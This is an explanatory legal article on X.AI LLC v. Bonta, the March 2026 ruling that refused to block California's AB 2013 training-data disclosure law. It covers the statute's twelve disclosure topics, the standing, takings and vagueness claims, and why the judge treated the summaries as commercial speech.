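# The First Amendment ruling in X.AI LLC v. Bonta: can California require AI developers to disclose their training data?

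## What does the law require, and what did xAI have to show to block it?

*X.AI LLC v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over a California statute that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data (the text, images and other material a model learns from). xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded and that makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, because his office would enforce the statute. Among other objections, xAI argues that the statute violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the US District Court for the Central District of California refused to block enforcement while the case continues, holding that xAI had not shown it would probably win. He did not rule that the statute is constitutional. xAI has appealed.

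### What developers must publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, on 28 September 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as sections 3110 and 3111 of California's Civil Code. Its supporters started from the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a model trained on poor data will tend to produce poor results. In *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing on the bill, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied the saying to consumers. They argued that Californians could not see the data behind AI products, and so could not make informed decisions when they bought them or handed over personal information to use them.

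The statute defines "developer" broadly. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a developer is any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" an AI system for members of the public to use. A substantial modification is a new version or update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. This includes the results of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. So a firm that fine-tunes another company's model and offers the result to the public seems to be a developer as well. The law does not cover a tool that a company builds only for its own affiliates, because affiliates are not "members of the public".

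The law covers free products as well as paid ones. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it has no company size threshold and no general exemption for models that anyone may download. It applies only to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or audio resembling their training data.

A developer must post documentation about its training data on its own website, and must do so before each new system or substantial modification reaches Californians. "Training" includes testing and validating a model as well as fine-tuning it. The core of the documentation is a "high-level summary" of the datasets, which has to cover twelve topics:

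1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
3. how many data points they contain;
4. what types of data points these are, which means the labels if the data has labels and its general characteristics if it has none;
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
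7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone;
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise altered the data, and for what purpose;
10. the period over which collection took place, and whether it is still going on;
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether development involved synthetic data, which is artificial data with some of the statistical features of a real sample.

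Six of the twelve topics begin with "whether", and a developer could answer most of those in one sentence each. The third topic appears to be the most competitively sensitive, but the developer may give the number of data points in general ranges and may estimate it for datasets that keep changing. No topic requires developers to disclose the datasets themselves, source code or proprietary algorithms, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, pointed out in an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party) supporting California on appeal.

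The statute doesn't specify how much detail a "high-level" summary needs. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI asked in its complaint whether a developer may name "the Internet" as a source or must name sources as specific as state and federal court websites or the Library of Congress. The twelve topics are a minimum, since the statute uses the phrase "not limited to" for both the documentation as a whole and the summary within it. The statute doesn't expressly permit developers to leave out trade secrets, but the law firm Pillsbury observed in *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (2024) that nothing in the bill overrides California's existing protection for them.

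Earlier drafts would have required more disclosure. The version an Assembly committee considered in April 2024 required a description of each dataset, including the format of the data points and sample values. By June, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), the bill asked for a "high-level summary" but still required sample values and covered all kinds of AI. The final text dropped the sample values and covers only generative AI. It also dropped a provision in the June draft that would have let developers rely on reasonably available information for systems already on offer before 2025. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that summer that the "not limited to" wording left companies unsure what they had to do, but the legislature kept it. The wording is still in place after a routine clean-up of the state's codes, with only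 a grammatical error corrected, according to AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

The duty goes back four years, covering systems released on or after 1 January 2022, including ones that few people still use. It covers all of xAI's models, since Grok-1 had its first limited release in November 2023. The company began gathering training data in March and April of that year, before the bill was introduced in January 2024. This timing matters most to xAI's trade secret claim. Courts ask what confidentiality the owner could reasonably have expected when it developed the information, so the law's retroactive reach could help xAI, as Sokhansanj (2026) noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

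Three kinds of system are exempt:

- systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity", a term that California's privacy law defines to include detecting breaches, resisting fraud and protecting people's physical safety;
- systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace;
- systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity.

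### How California could enforce it

AB 2013 requires disclosure but sets no penalty for failing to comply. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General sue over unlawful business practices. Those could include failing to post a required summary or posting one that the state considers not detailed enough. The Assembly committee's staff pointed to this route while the bill was pending, and Popular AI reports that the state Justice Department later asked for money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty.

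Much therefore depends on the Attorney General's discretion. When Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026, the Attorney General's office had issued no guidance on how much detail it expected and had started no enforcement action. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries without suing.

### The case up to the order

xAI filed its complaint on Monday 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In it the company called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", a phrase that Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025) quoted in its opening sentence. The next day xAI posted a short disclosure of its own. It explained why in a footnote to its later motion, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026): the document was a precaution, "high-level" and "limited", and gave away no trade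 secrets, but California might well find it insufficient.

xAI filed that motion on 16 January 2026. Bonta's office opposed it on 2 February, arguing that the law requires "only the disclosure of factual and commercial information", as quoted in MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). xAI replied on 9 February. Judge Bernal heard argument on 23 February and asked the state for a further filing. The state submitted it four days later, and xAI responded on 2 March.

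The order came two days after that, on Wednesday 4 March. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported it at 23:28 GMT that day, which was mid-afternoon in California. Some accounts, including Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026), wrongly date it to Thursday 5 March.

### Whether xAI could sue at all

A federal court may decide a dispute only if the plaintiff has standing. This means the plaintiff has suffered or faces an injury, the defendant's conduct is the cause, and a court order can remedy the injury. California argued that xAI lacked standing because the state had taken no action against the company.

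Judge Bernal disagreed. This account of his reasoning comes from PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication whose report follows the order closely. A company can challenge a law before the state sues to enforce it if the threat of enforcement is credible. xAI had complied only in part and plainly did not want to disclose more, and the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, which binds the district court, such a refusal is enough to make the threat credible.

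California could probably have weakened xAI's position by declaring the December disclosure sufficient. Sokhansanj had made the related point about the merits that if the Attorney General accepts very general summaries, developers will find it hard to argue that compliance means giving up valuable secrets. The state did not commit itself, so both questions remained open.

### What a preliminary injunction requires

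xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped the Attorney General from enforcing AB 2013 until the court decided the case. Judges grant such orders early, usually before the two sides have exchanged evidence, and an injunction against a statute suspends something that an elected legislature enacted. The standard is correspondingly demanding. In its motion xAI set out four things it had to show:

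- a substantial likelihood that it would succeed on the merits;
- a substantial threat of irreparable injury, meaning harm that a later judgment could not undo;
- that this injury outweighs the harm an injunction would do to the state;
- that an injunction is in the public interest.

The plaintiff must establish all four factors, and the court considers the first, likelihood of success, before the others. Judge Bernal called it a "threshold inquiry" in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on a law professors' blog that reproduces much of the order. The other three factors concern the consequences of waiting for a final judgment. If the law is probably valid, xAI will probably have to obey it eventually, so there is little reason to suspend it in the meantime. A judge who finds no likelihood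 of success therefore doesn't need to weigh the rest. xAI's lawyers accordingly devoted about fourteen pages of their motion to the first factor and roughly one to the other three combined.

The judge found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but not a likelihood. A claim can fall short of what a court wants to see before suspending a statute on a thin record and still succeed at trial. Jason Loring, a lawyer at Jones Walker, similarly wrote in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) that the court was not endorsing the law's constitutionality.

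### The takings and vagueness claims

xAI brought three constitutional claims, and the judge found a likelihood of success on none of them. Two are separate from the question of compelled speech.

The first rests on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Trade secrets can be property, and Goodwin's *xAI Challenges California's Training Data* (2026) summarises what xAI considered secret: how its datasets further the purpose of its models, how many data points it uses (including tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes), what types of data it chose, and any source more specific than the internet at large. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but faulted xAI for "generalized, abstract pleading" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson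 and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). According to PPC Land, the company had described the AI industry at length without alleging that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

The vagueness claim rests on the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which requires laws to give people fair notice of what they must do. The judge conceded that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but a precise list of topics follows it, and xAI had easily used "dataset", a word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint. The statute refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to datasets used in its "development". The judge wanted evidence of legislative intent and industry usage before deciding whether those differ.

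Another part of the vagueness argument failed for a reason that also limits the speech claim. xAI had asked whether it would have to make disclosures for systems it licensed from others, or for systems developed by others that it had incorporated and optimised. The judge declined to answer because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems. He wrote that xAI was bringing an as-applied challenge. Such a challenge claims that a law is unconstitutional in its effect on the particular plaintiff, while a facial challenge attacks the law as written, regardless of who the plaintiff is. An as-applied plaintiff has to argue from its own circumstances, so it cannot rely on difficulties that other developers might face.

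The judge's description does not quite match xAI's filings. In the notice that opens its motion, xAI challenged the law as vague both on its face and as applied, but the notice clearly limits the speech and takings claims to the law as applied to xAI. If xAI eventually wins on speech, the judgment will concern what California may demand from xAI, and other developers would have to argue that the same reasoning applies to them.

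### Compelled speech and the three tests

xAI came closest to succeeding on its speech claim. The First Amendment restricts laws that silence people, and it also restricts compelled speech, which is speech that a law forces a person or company to make. In the classic case, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), which xAI cited in its motion, the Supreme Court held that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. But governments often require businesses to provide information, such as ingredient lists and drug labels, and courts uphold many of these requirements. Whether a law is upheld depends heavily on which test the court applies. The three tests at issue here are listed below, from strictest to most lenient.

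Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a government to pass. The state must prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, meaning those that apply to speech because of its subject or message.

The Central Hudson test comes from a 1980 Supreme Court decision about an electric utility's advertising. It applies to commercial speech, which is tied to buying and selling and which the First Amendment protects less than other speech. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary, a standard called intermediate scrutiny.

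The Zauderer test, from a 1985 decision on lawyers' advertisements, is the easiest for a required disclosure to pass. The disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate state purpose, and not unduly burdensome. This test is more lenient than Central Hudson, although PPC Land describes it as stricter.

xAI asked for strict scrutiny, and argued that AB 2013 would fail whichever test the court chose. California answered that the law concerns commercial speech, so that strict scrutiny has no place. Judge Bernal agreed with the state, at least for the purposes of the motion, and applied Central Hudson.

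## Why did xAI say the law must meet the strictest test?

xAI gave two reasons why AB 2013 should face strict scrutiny. The law is content-based, it argued, because it forces the company to say specific things about its models. xAI also accused California of viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. Judge Bernal accepted the starting point of the first argument, though not its conclusion. The second argument did not persuade him.

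xAI's First Amendment argument fills only about three pages of its motion, against eight for the takings claim. The company developed parts of it further in a later brief to the Supreme Court.

### The right not to state facts

xAI started from the principle, stated by the Supreme Court in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina* (1988), that freedom of speech includes deciding "what not to say". But the flag salute in *Barnette* is a poor comparison for a training-data summary, which reports sources, dates and quantities rather than professing loyalty as a child does by saluting a flag.

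xAI cited *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995). The Court held that Massachusetts could not make the private organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade include a group whose message they did not want to convey. It added that the right to choose one's words covers "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid". That line helps xAI a good deal, but the result in *Hurley* did not depend on it, because the organisers objected to a message, not a fact. In the same passage, the Court said governments can require factual, uncontroversial information in commercial advertising. xAI acknowledged this exception in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supported drug makers fighting an Oregon price-reporting law. It filed the brief three weeks after Judge Bernal's order.

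In that brief xAI argued at greater length that companies have the same right to stay silent as individuals, and don't lose it because they speak for money. It added that silence may even be more valuable to a business than speech. xAI described its training process as the "secret sauce" that gives its models an edge, and said that talking about it would reveal to rivals what makes the company successful. It also argued that courts should not ask why a speaker prefers silence, again quoting *Hurley* for the point that the choice is presumptively beyond the government's control "whatever the reason".

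xAI's interest differs from that of the schoolchildren in *Barnette*, who did not want to profess something against their conscience. xAI wants to keep a competitive advantage, which trade secret law and the Takings Clause protect more directly. The difference doesn't matter if a court may not ask why a speaker objects, but that rule comes from cases about fully protected speech. xAI quoted *Riley* on the "constitutional equivalence of compelled speech and compelled silence", including the Court's limit that the statement applies "in the context of fully protected expression". xAI and California disagree about whether a training-data summary belongs in that context.

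### How an order to speak becomes content-based

A law against criticising the governor is obviously content-based. It is less obvious that a disclosure requirement is. xAI got from one to the other in four steps:

1. The First Amendment protects a choice to say nothing, even about facts.
2. An order to say something changes the content of what the speaker says.
3. AB 2013 orders xAI to say specific things about its datasets, so it is content-based.
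4. A content-based law has to survive strict scrutiny.

The second step also comes from *Riley*. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors the percentage of contributions they had collected that were "actually turned over to charity". The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, even though the percentage was a fact that donors would presumably have liked to know. It reasoned that making people say what they would not otherwise say "necessarily alters the content of the speech".

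xAI's other main example was *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*. A California law required crisis pregnancy centres, which try to steer women away from abortion, to pass on a message that the state had drafted. It told clients that California offered free or low-cost abortion services. The Court treated this as a content-based rule because it made the centres deliver "a particular message". xAI told Judge Bernal that the law had therefore triggered strict scrutiny, which slightly overstates the decision. The Court held that this notice would fail even intermediate scrutiny, so it never had to apply the stricter test.

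AB 2013 resembles the *Riley* law more than the *NIFLA* one, because California has not written a script for xAI and the company describes its data in its own words. California's position is also stronger than it would be under the *Riley* law, which made fundraisers disclose an unwelcome figure during their own appeal, when it would do the most damage. A training-data summary goes on a web page. xAI can advertise Grok as before, and AB 2013 does not require the chatbot to mention the summary.

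xAI would turn this point around. In its Supreme Court brief it objected that the Oregon law applied even when a drug maker was "not speaking at all". On that view, a state that adds a fact to an advertisement is at least regulating speech that the company chose to make, while a state that demands a web page from a silent company is creating the speech from nothing. The objection has some force, and it returns when the question is whether such speech can count as commercial.

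The larger problem with the four steps is that they apply to almost every mandatory disclosure. An ingredient list, for example, makes a food company say specific things that it might prefer to leave out. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology called AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" in its brief for the appeal. Courts don't apply strict scrutiny to ingredient labels, so the reasoning in *Riley* must have an exception, and the disagreement is over how wide it is. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), both of the Institute for Law & AI, describe First Amendment doctrine in roughly this way in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, with strict scrutiny as the default and commercial speech as the exception.

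### What the judge accepted

Judge Bernal started from the same default. He first asked whether AB 2013 requires companies to report to the government or to communicate directly with the public, and decided it was the latter. Under *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision on the Oregon law, courts generally apply strict scrutiny to a requirement to disclose directly to the public unless the speech it compels is commercial. PPC Land reported this part of his reasoning, and Sokhansanj and Arnold describe it similarly, but it does not appear in the long extracts that The Volokh Conspiracy published.

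The audience matters because a company that files a form is speaking to the regulator, which can keep the form confidential or publish it in the government's own name. AB 2013 instead requires the developer to publish the information on its own website. The Supreme Court relied on a similar difference in *Riley*. It suggested that North Carolina could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file, which would inform donors without forcing fundraisers to say anything to them.

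California could have chosen that design by having developers send their summaries to a state agency, which would then post them. That would have weakened the comparison with *Riley*, but it would not have protected xAI's trade secrets once the agency published them. It also would not have guaranteed a lenient test. In its motion, xAI cited *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies submit reports on their content moderation.

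xAI lost the motion, but the judge did not reject this part of its argument. If the judge had decided the summaries were not commercial speech, AB 2013 would have faced strict scrutiny and probably failed it.

xAI's remaining complaint is that the exception gives silence less protection than speech. Suppose Oregon had banned drug makers from explaining their prices, xAI told the Supreme Court. It could hardly imagine the Ninth Circuit applying anything other than strict scrutiny to the ban, so an order to explain prices should meet the same test. The symmetry is appealing for political speech. It is less convincing for commercial speech, which courts protect partly because of what buyers learn from it. A ban on explaining prices leaves buyers knowing less, while a disclosure requirement usually leaves them knowing more.

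### The exemptions as evidence of viewpoint discrimination

The viewpoint argument might have given xAI a second route to strict scrutiny, even if the judge decided that the summaries were commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold call viewpoint-based rules "an especially disfavored subset" of content-based ones, because what the First Amendment most clearly forbids is the government taking sides between opinions.

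xAI found its first evidence in the three exemptions, for security systems, aircraft systems and national defence systems. All three turn on a system's purpose, and xAI called these purposes "proxies for viewpoint discrimination". California, it said, had decided that training data for security, aviation or military models was important enough to keep secret, while training data for a creative-writing model was not.

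The viewpoint argument is weak because the exemptions don't depend on anyone's opinions. A developer of a fraud-detection system is exempt whether it leans left or right, and a developer of creative-writing software has to publish a summary whatever its stories are about. Sokhansanj also judged, before the ruling, that exemptions for security and defence "do not obviously constitute viewpoint or content discrimination". The precedent xAI cited, *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), doesn't quite fit either. In that case, which was about billboards, the Supreme Court warned that a law might use "purpose" as a stand-in for subject matter. That could make the exemptions content-based but not viewpoint-based, and xAI already had a stronger argument that AB 2013 was content-based.

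The exemptions also have more ordinary explanations. Consumers cannot choose or buy the exempt defence systems, so a law meant to inform consumers has no reason to cover them. Publishing how someone trained a system to resist fraud might help fraudsters. In a footnote to its takings argument, xAI itself cited the same exemptions as proof that California "clearly recognizes this information as valuable". A state can value secrecy for military systems without favouring any opinion, so the footnote does not fit well with xAI's viewpoint claim three pages later.

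Neither The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts nor PPC Land's account includes a separate answer from the judge on the exemptions. His reported answers are about xAI's other evidence, which came from the legislative history.

### Who wanted to expose bias?

xAI quoted two phrases from an analysis that the Senate Rules Committee's staff prepared in August 2024, shortly before the bill passed. One gave the purpose of the bill as helping to "identify and mitigate biases". The other referred to "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". According to xAI, California was forcing developers to reveal their sources so that the state could look for views it disliked.

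Judge Bernal traced the second phrase to the California Labor Federation, a union group that had argued for the bill. He found that the words did not come from a legislator or appear in the bill, according to the passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy. The source matters because staff analyses of bills routinely set out what supporters and opponents say. If a court treated those arguments as the legislature's motive, any lobby group could make a law constitutionally suspect through the arguments it made in support.

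xAI had leaned on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court relied on a legislature's "expressed statement of purpose" to conclude that a law was aimed at a particular viewpoint. The comparison shows what xAI lacked. Vermont had restricted the use of prescription records in drug marketing, and its legislature had adopted formal findings that the marketing worked against the state's goals. Nothing xAI cited from AB 2013's history comes close to that.

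The judge's published answer does not address the shorter phrase "identify and mitigate biases", which xAI presented as the law's own stated purpose. But bias in training data need not be political. A model trained mostly on the medical records of one group of patients may give worse advice to others, and wanting to detect that problem does not favour any opinion. The judge also used a medical example, and saw "nothing political" in a consumer wanting to know whether a developer used certain medical or scientific data in order to decide whether the model is reliable enough.

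### Can questions about inputs change outputs?

xAI argued that datasets are the "knowledge base" from which a model reaches its conclusions, so a state that forces developers to reveal them "indirectly attempts to influence" the views their models express. This part of the viewpoint argument does not depend on what any lobbyist said. In a separate passage on vagueness, the company described how the law might have this influence, saying that developers unsure of what it required might drop datasets they feared California would consider too biased.

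The mechanism is plausible. Like a food company that has to list an unpopular ingredient, a developer that has to name an unpopular source has a reason to stop using it. A model trained without that source may answer some questions differently, so disclosure can affect outputs even if the state never gives an order about them. The judge observed that the statute contains no sign of such a plan, but that doesn't rule out this effect.

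Viewpoint discrimination is much harder to show. AB 2013 applies the same twelve topics to every developer it covers, and public pressure could come from any political direction. Customers may avoid a model because its data comes from a conservative website or a progressive one. The judge accepted that some people would use the summaries this way. He called perceived political bias "only one of many potential metrics" and said consumers were entitled to consider it. California does not take a side merely by making accurate information available, even if private customers react to it.

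AB 2013 leaves developers free to choose their training data, so the state could not use it to punish a developer for having biased data. A company could train a model entirely on one political party's newsletters, say so in its summary, and comply. That separates AB 2013 from the laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which xAI also cited. In that case, the Supreme Court discussed a Texas law that restricted which posts social media platforms could remove or demote, and said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance".

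One of the twelve topics comes closer to a contested subject than the others. Developers must say whether they cleaned or modified their datasets and explain the "intended purpose" of doing so. A company that had filtered its data to correct what it regarded as political slant would apparently have to say something about that decision, but it could describe its purpose in its own words and would not have to accept California's idea of slant. Sokhansanj and Arnold make a similar distinction. They think training-data laws are easier to defend when they require facts, such as where the data came from, than when they require judgments, such as an assessment of possible bias. AB 2013 does not require such an assessment.

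xAI's argument could become stronger with evidence. Because its speech claim concerns only its own situation, the company could try to show that it had abandoned a particular dataset out of fear of the Attorney General, or that his office had demanded more detail from developers whose views he disliked. Its motion offered the first possibility as a prediction about developers in general. It did not name a dataset that xAI had dropped.

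xAI has kept the argument alive all the same. Its opening brief on appeal called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, was still alleging both compelled speech and viewpoint discrimination in July 2026, and still asking for strict scrutiny, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The viewpoint argument is absent from its Supreme Court brief, though a case about drug prices gave it little occasion to raise AI bias. California's answer on appeal goes to the exception that decided the motion. The state told the Ninth Circuit that facts which help people choose between AI systems are "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

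## Why did the judge treat training-data summaries as commercial speech?

Judge Bernal concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because training-data summaries tell people about a product they might use. A summary does not look much like commercial speech, since xAI sells nothing by posting one and would rather not post one at all. The judge relied on *Stolfi*, which the Ninth Circuit had decided about six months earlier. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result on another California disclosure law, so much of the dispute is about whether AB 2013 is more like that law or the one in *Stolfi*.

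### A definition made for advertising

The Supreme Court's core definition of commercial speech is "speech which does no more than propose a commercial transaction". A shop sign giving the price of aspirin fits easily. Many advertisements do more than that, and the Court dealt with a mixed case in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983). A maker of contraceptives wanted to mail pamphlets to people who had not asked for them, which a federal law restricted. The pamphlets promoted its products but also discussed venereal disease and family planning, and the company argued that this educational material earned them full protection. The Court held that they were commercial speech all the same, and pointed to three features:

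- the company conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements;
- they referred to particular products;
- the company had an economic motive for mailing them.

Lawyers call these the Bolger factors. The Court said that speech can be commercial without having all three, and that a reference to a product is not enough on its own. The Ninth Circuit starts with the core definition, uses the factors as guides, and then looks for a "common-sense distinction" between commercial speech and other speech.

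xAI wants a firmer rule. On appeal it told the Ninth Circuit that the Supreme Court had "defined" commercial speech narrowly, citing *United States v. United Foods* (2001). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology pointed out that the word just before "defined" in that opinion is "usually".

A training-data summary has only one of the three features, a reference to a particular product, such as a version of Grok. It is not an advertisement, and xAI has no economic motive to publish it. But nearly every mandatory disclosure lacks that motive, because legislatures seldom need to require what companies already have a commercial reason to publish. A food company gains nothing by telling shoppers about saturated fat, to take one of the nonprofit's examples. Motive is therefore much less useful for classifying speech that exists only because a law requires it than for classifying speech a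 company chose to make, as in *Bolger*.

### What Oregon asked drug makers to explain

This mismatch was central to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon's law, which dates from 2018, covers prescription drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment, if the price rose by 10 per cent or more over the previous calendar year. The manufacturer has to report to a state agency:

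- the drug's current price, its launch price and its yearly increases over five years;
- how long it has been on the market, and any generic version;
- the year's sales revenue and profit;
- the costs of making, marketing and distributing it, and of continuing safety research;
- how much public money paid for its development;
- the ten highest prices that buyers in other countries paid;
- "the factors that contributed to the price increase".

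Most of the argument was about that last item. A state regulation had expanded it into a narrative explanation of all the major "financial and nonfinancial" factors behind the decision. The agency made the narrative voluntary while the appeal was pending, but the statute still requires the factors themselves.

The agency posts the reports on its website but withholds trade secrets unless it finds that the public interest requires disclosure. By December 2023, manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to the drug makers' trade association, PhRMA, and the state had published none of them.

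PhRMA sued in 2019. The trial judge agreed with Oregon that the reports were commercial speech but struck down the reporting requirement under the Central Hudson test. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in August 2025, voting two to one on the speech claim. Judge Lucy Koh wrote the majority opinion.

Koh would have preferred not to apply the *Bolger* tests for commercial speech to reports to a government agency. She called the tests "inapt" for such reports because they lead to odd results. If Oregon had made drug makers announce their price increases in television advertisements, for example, courts using the traditional tests would probably treat that as commercial speech and review it leniently, although it would intrude far more on the companies' own message than an annual report does. She thought courts should apply strict scrutiny to a required report to government only when it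 demands a political or ideological statement. She did not adopt that approach as the court's holding, because Oregon also won under the ordinary one. Her approach would not directly help California, because AB 2013 makes developers speak to the public themselves.

Applying the ordinary approach, Koh cited earlier Ninth Circuit cases about disclosures that proposed no transaction. In one, San Francisco landlords had to give tenants contact details for tenants' rights groups before negotiating to buy them out. In another, phone retailers in Berkeley had to tell customers about federal guidelines on exposure to radio waves. The Ninth Circuit had treated both disclosures as commercial speech because, it now explained, they gave parties to "actual or potential" transactions information about those transactions. Oregon's reports did the same for people and institutions that buy drugs, and the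 legislature had said it wanted to help purchasers negotiate discounts.

Koh added that the information had "no independent expressive meaning" outside the sale of drugs. The amount a company spends on distributing a particular pill means very little to anyone who is not interested in buying, selling or paying for it. This part of the opinion does the most to limit what counts as commercial speech, and it matters for AB 2013.

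PhRMA also objected that the reports exposed internal decision-making. The majority answered that the association had cited no authority for considering confidentiality in the First Amendment analysis. That answer is bad for xAI, whose main reason for not disclosing is secrecy. But Koh also noted that Oregon lets manufacturers mark information as a trade secret. AB 2013 has no comparable procedure.

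### The pickup truck

Judge Carlos Bea dissented on the speech claim, though he accepted much of the Oregon law. He thought the state could probably require disclosure of prices, sales revenue and how long a drug had been on the market. He objected to forced disclosure of what he called pricing strategy, in which he included costs, profits and, above all, the factors behind a price increase.

Bea wrote that someone buying a Ford pickup would not expect the dealer to explain everything that influenced its price, including management's internal estimates of what competitors might charge. His test was whether the content resembles something a seller would normally disclose when proposing a sale. A price increase meets that test and a company's private reasoning does not, whether the information appears in an advertisement or a government report. That consistency makes Bea's test a fair answer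 to Koh's television example.

Bea also accused the majority of using a "newly minted test" with two parts, only one of which affects the result. The first part is whether a disclosure improves the flow of commercial information, and almost any disclosure does. The result then depends on whether the disclosure is "incidental to a commercial transaction", a phrase with no obvious boundary.

The two judges disagreed about how much Oregon required manufacturers to disclose. Koh relied on a statement by the state's lawyer that a short list would be enough: "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return". Bea replied that, according to the lawyer, the list also had to actually explain the price increase. A manufacturer that raised its price because it expected tariffs to hurt its competitors would have to say so. Bea's reading seems better, since the statute requires manufacturers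 to disclose the factors behind an increase, whatever they are. But his point is about a company's reasons, and AB 2013 requires developers to disclose few of those.

### A law that asked for opinions

The other precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). X Corp., Musk's social media company, challenged AB 587, a California law that required large platforms to report to the Attorney General twice a year on six categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, foreign political interference, and the distribution of controlled substances. Each platform had to state whether its terms of service defined these categories and, if so, how. It also had to describe its policies on them and give figures for the posts it had flagged and acted on.

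A trial judge had treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the law. The appeal panel unanimously reversed. It applied the core definition and the Bolger factors, and found that the reports proposed no transaction, were not advertisements and served no economic motive for the company. So far, these findings could also apply to the summaries that AB 2013 requires.

The panel distinguished these reports from a platform's terms of service. It said the terms may well be commercial speech, because they tell users what they are agreeing to, but a platform's "opinions about and reasons for" those terms are different. To report whether posts about election fraud count as misinformation, a company has to reveal its position in a political argument. The panel thought that even a truthful answer that the company had no definition of misinformation would reveal a position, and one that would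 attract criticism.

In *Stolfi*, Koh distinguished *X Corp.* by reasoning that people argue about the meaning of hate speech apart from any company's terms of service, whereas a drug's distribution costs matter only in connection with the drug. Bea disagreed, arguing that AB 587 also required companies to disclose historical facts, namely how they had chosen to define and moderate content. To show that drug prices are a political issue too, he cited a September 2024 Gallup poll in which 47 per cent of respondents ranked reducing drug costs as the most important election issue or among the most important.

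The two laws are hard to distinguish because both made companies report facts about their own decisions on a disputed subject. But AB 2013 is easier to classify as commercial speech than Oregon's law was, because most of its twelve topics concern what is in the datasets, where they came from and when the developer collected them. A developer can answer those without defending a policy or taking a side.

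### Medical data and the choice of a model

Judge Bernal grouped AB 2013 with Oregon's law. He quoted the rule about information for parties to actual or potential transactions and wrote, "That is precisely what A.B. 2013 does." According to the passage in The Volokh Conspiracy, he reasoned that people choosing among AI models need this information to decide whether to use xAI's model, or rely on its output, rather than a competitor's.

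The judge used the example of a consumer asking about medical data to show that such questions need not be political, and it also shows why the answers can be commercial. A clinic might be choosing a system to help draft advice for patients. AB 2013 requires each developer to name the sources or owners of its datasets and describe the types of data in them. If one summary lists clinical literature and another lists only public web pages, the clinic learns something about two products it might pay for. That information is of little interest to the clinic except in deciding whether to use one of them. The example therefore fits *Stolfi* well, regardless of how much a summary would actually reveal.

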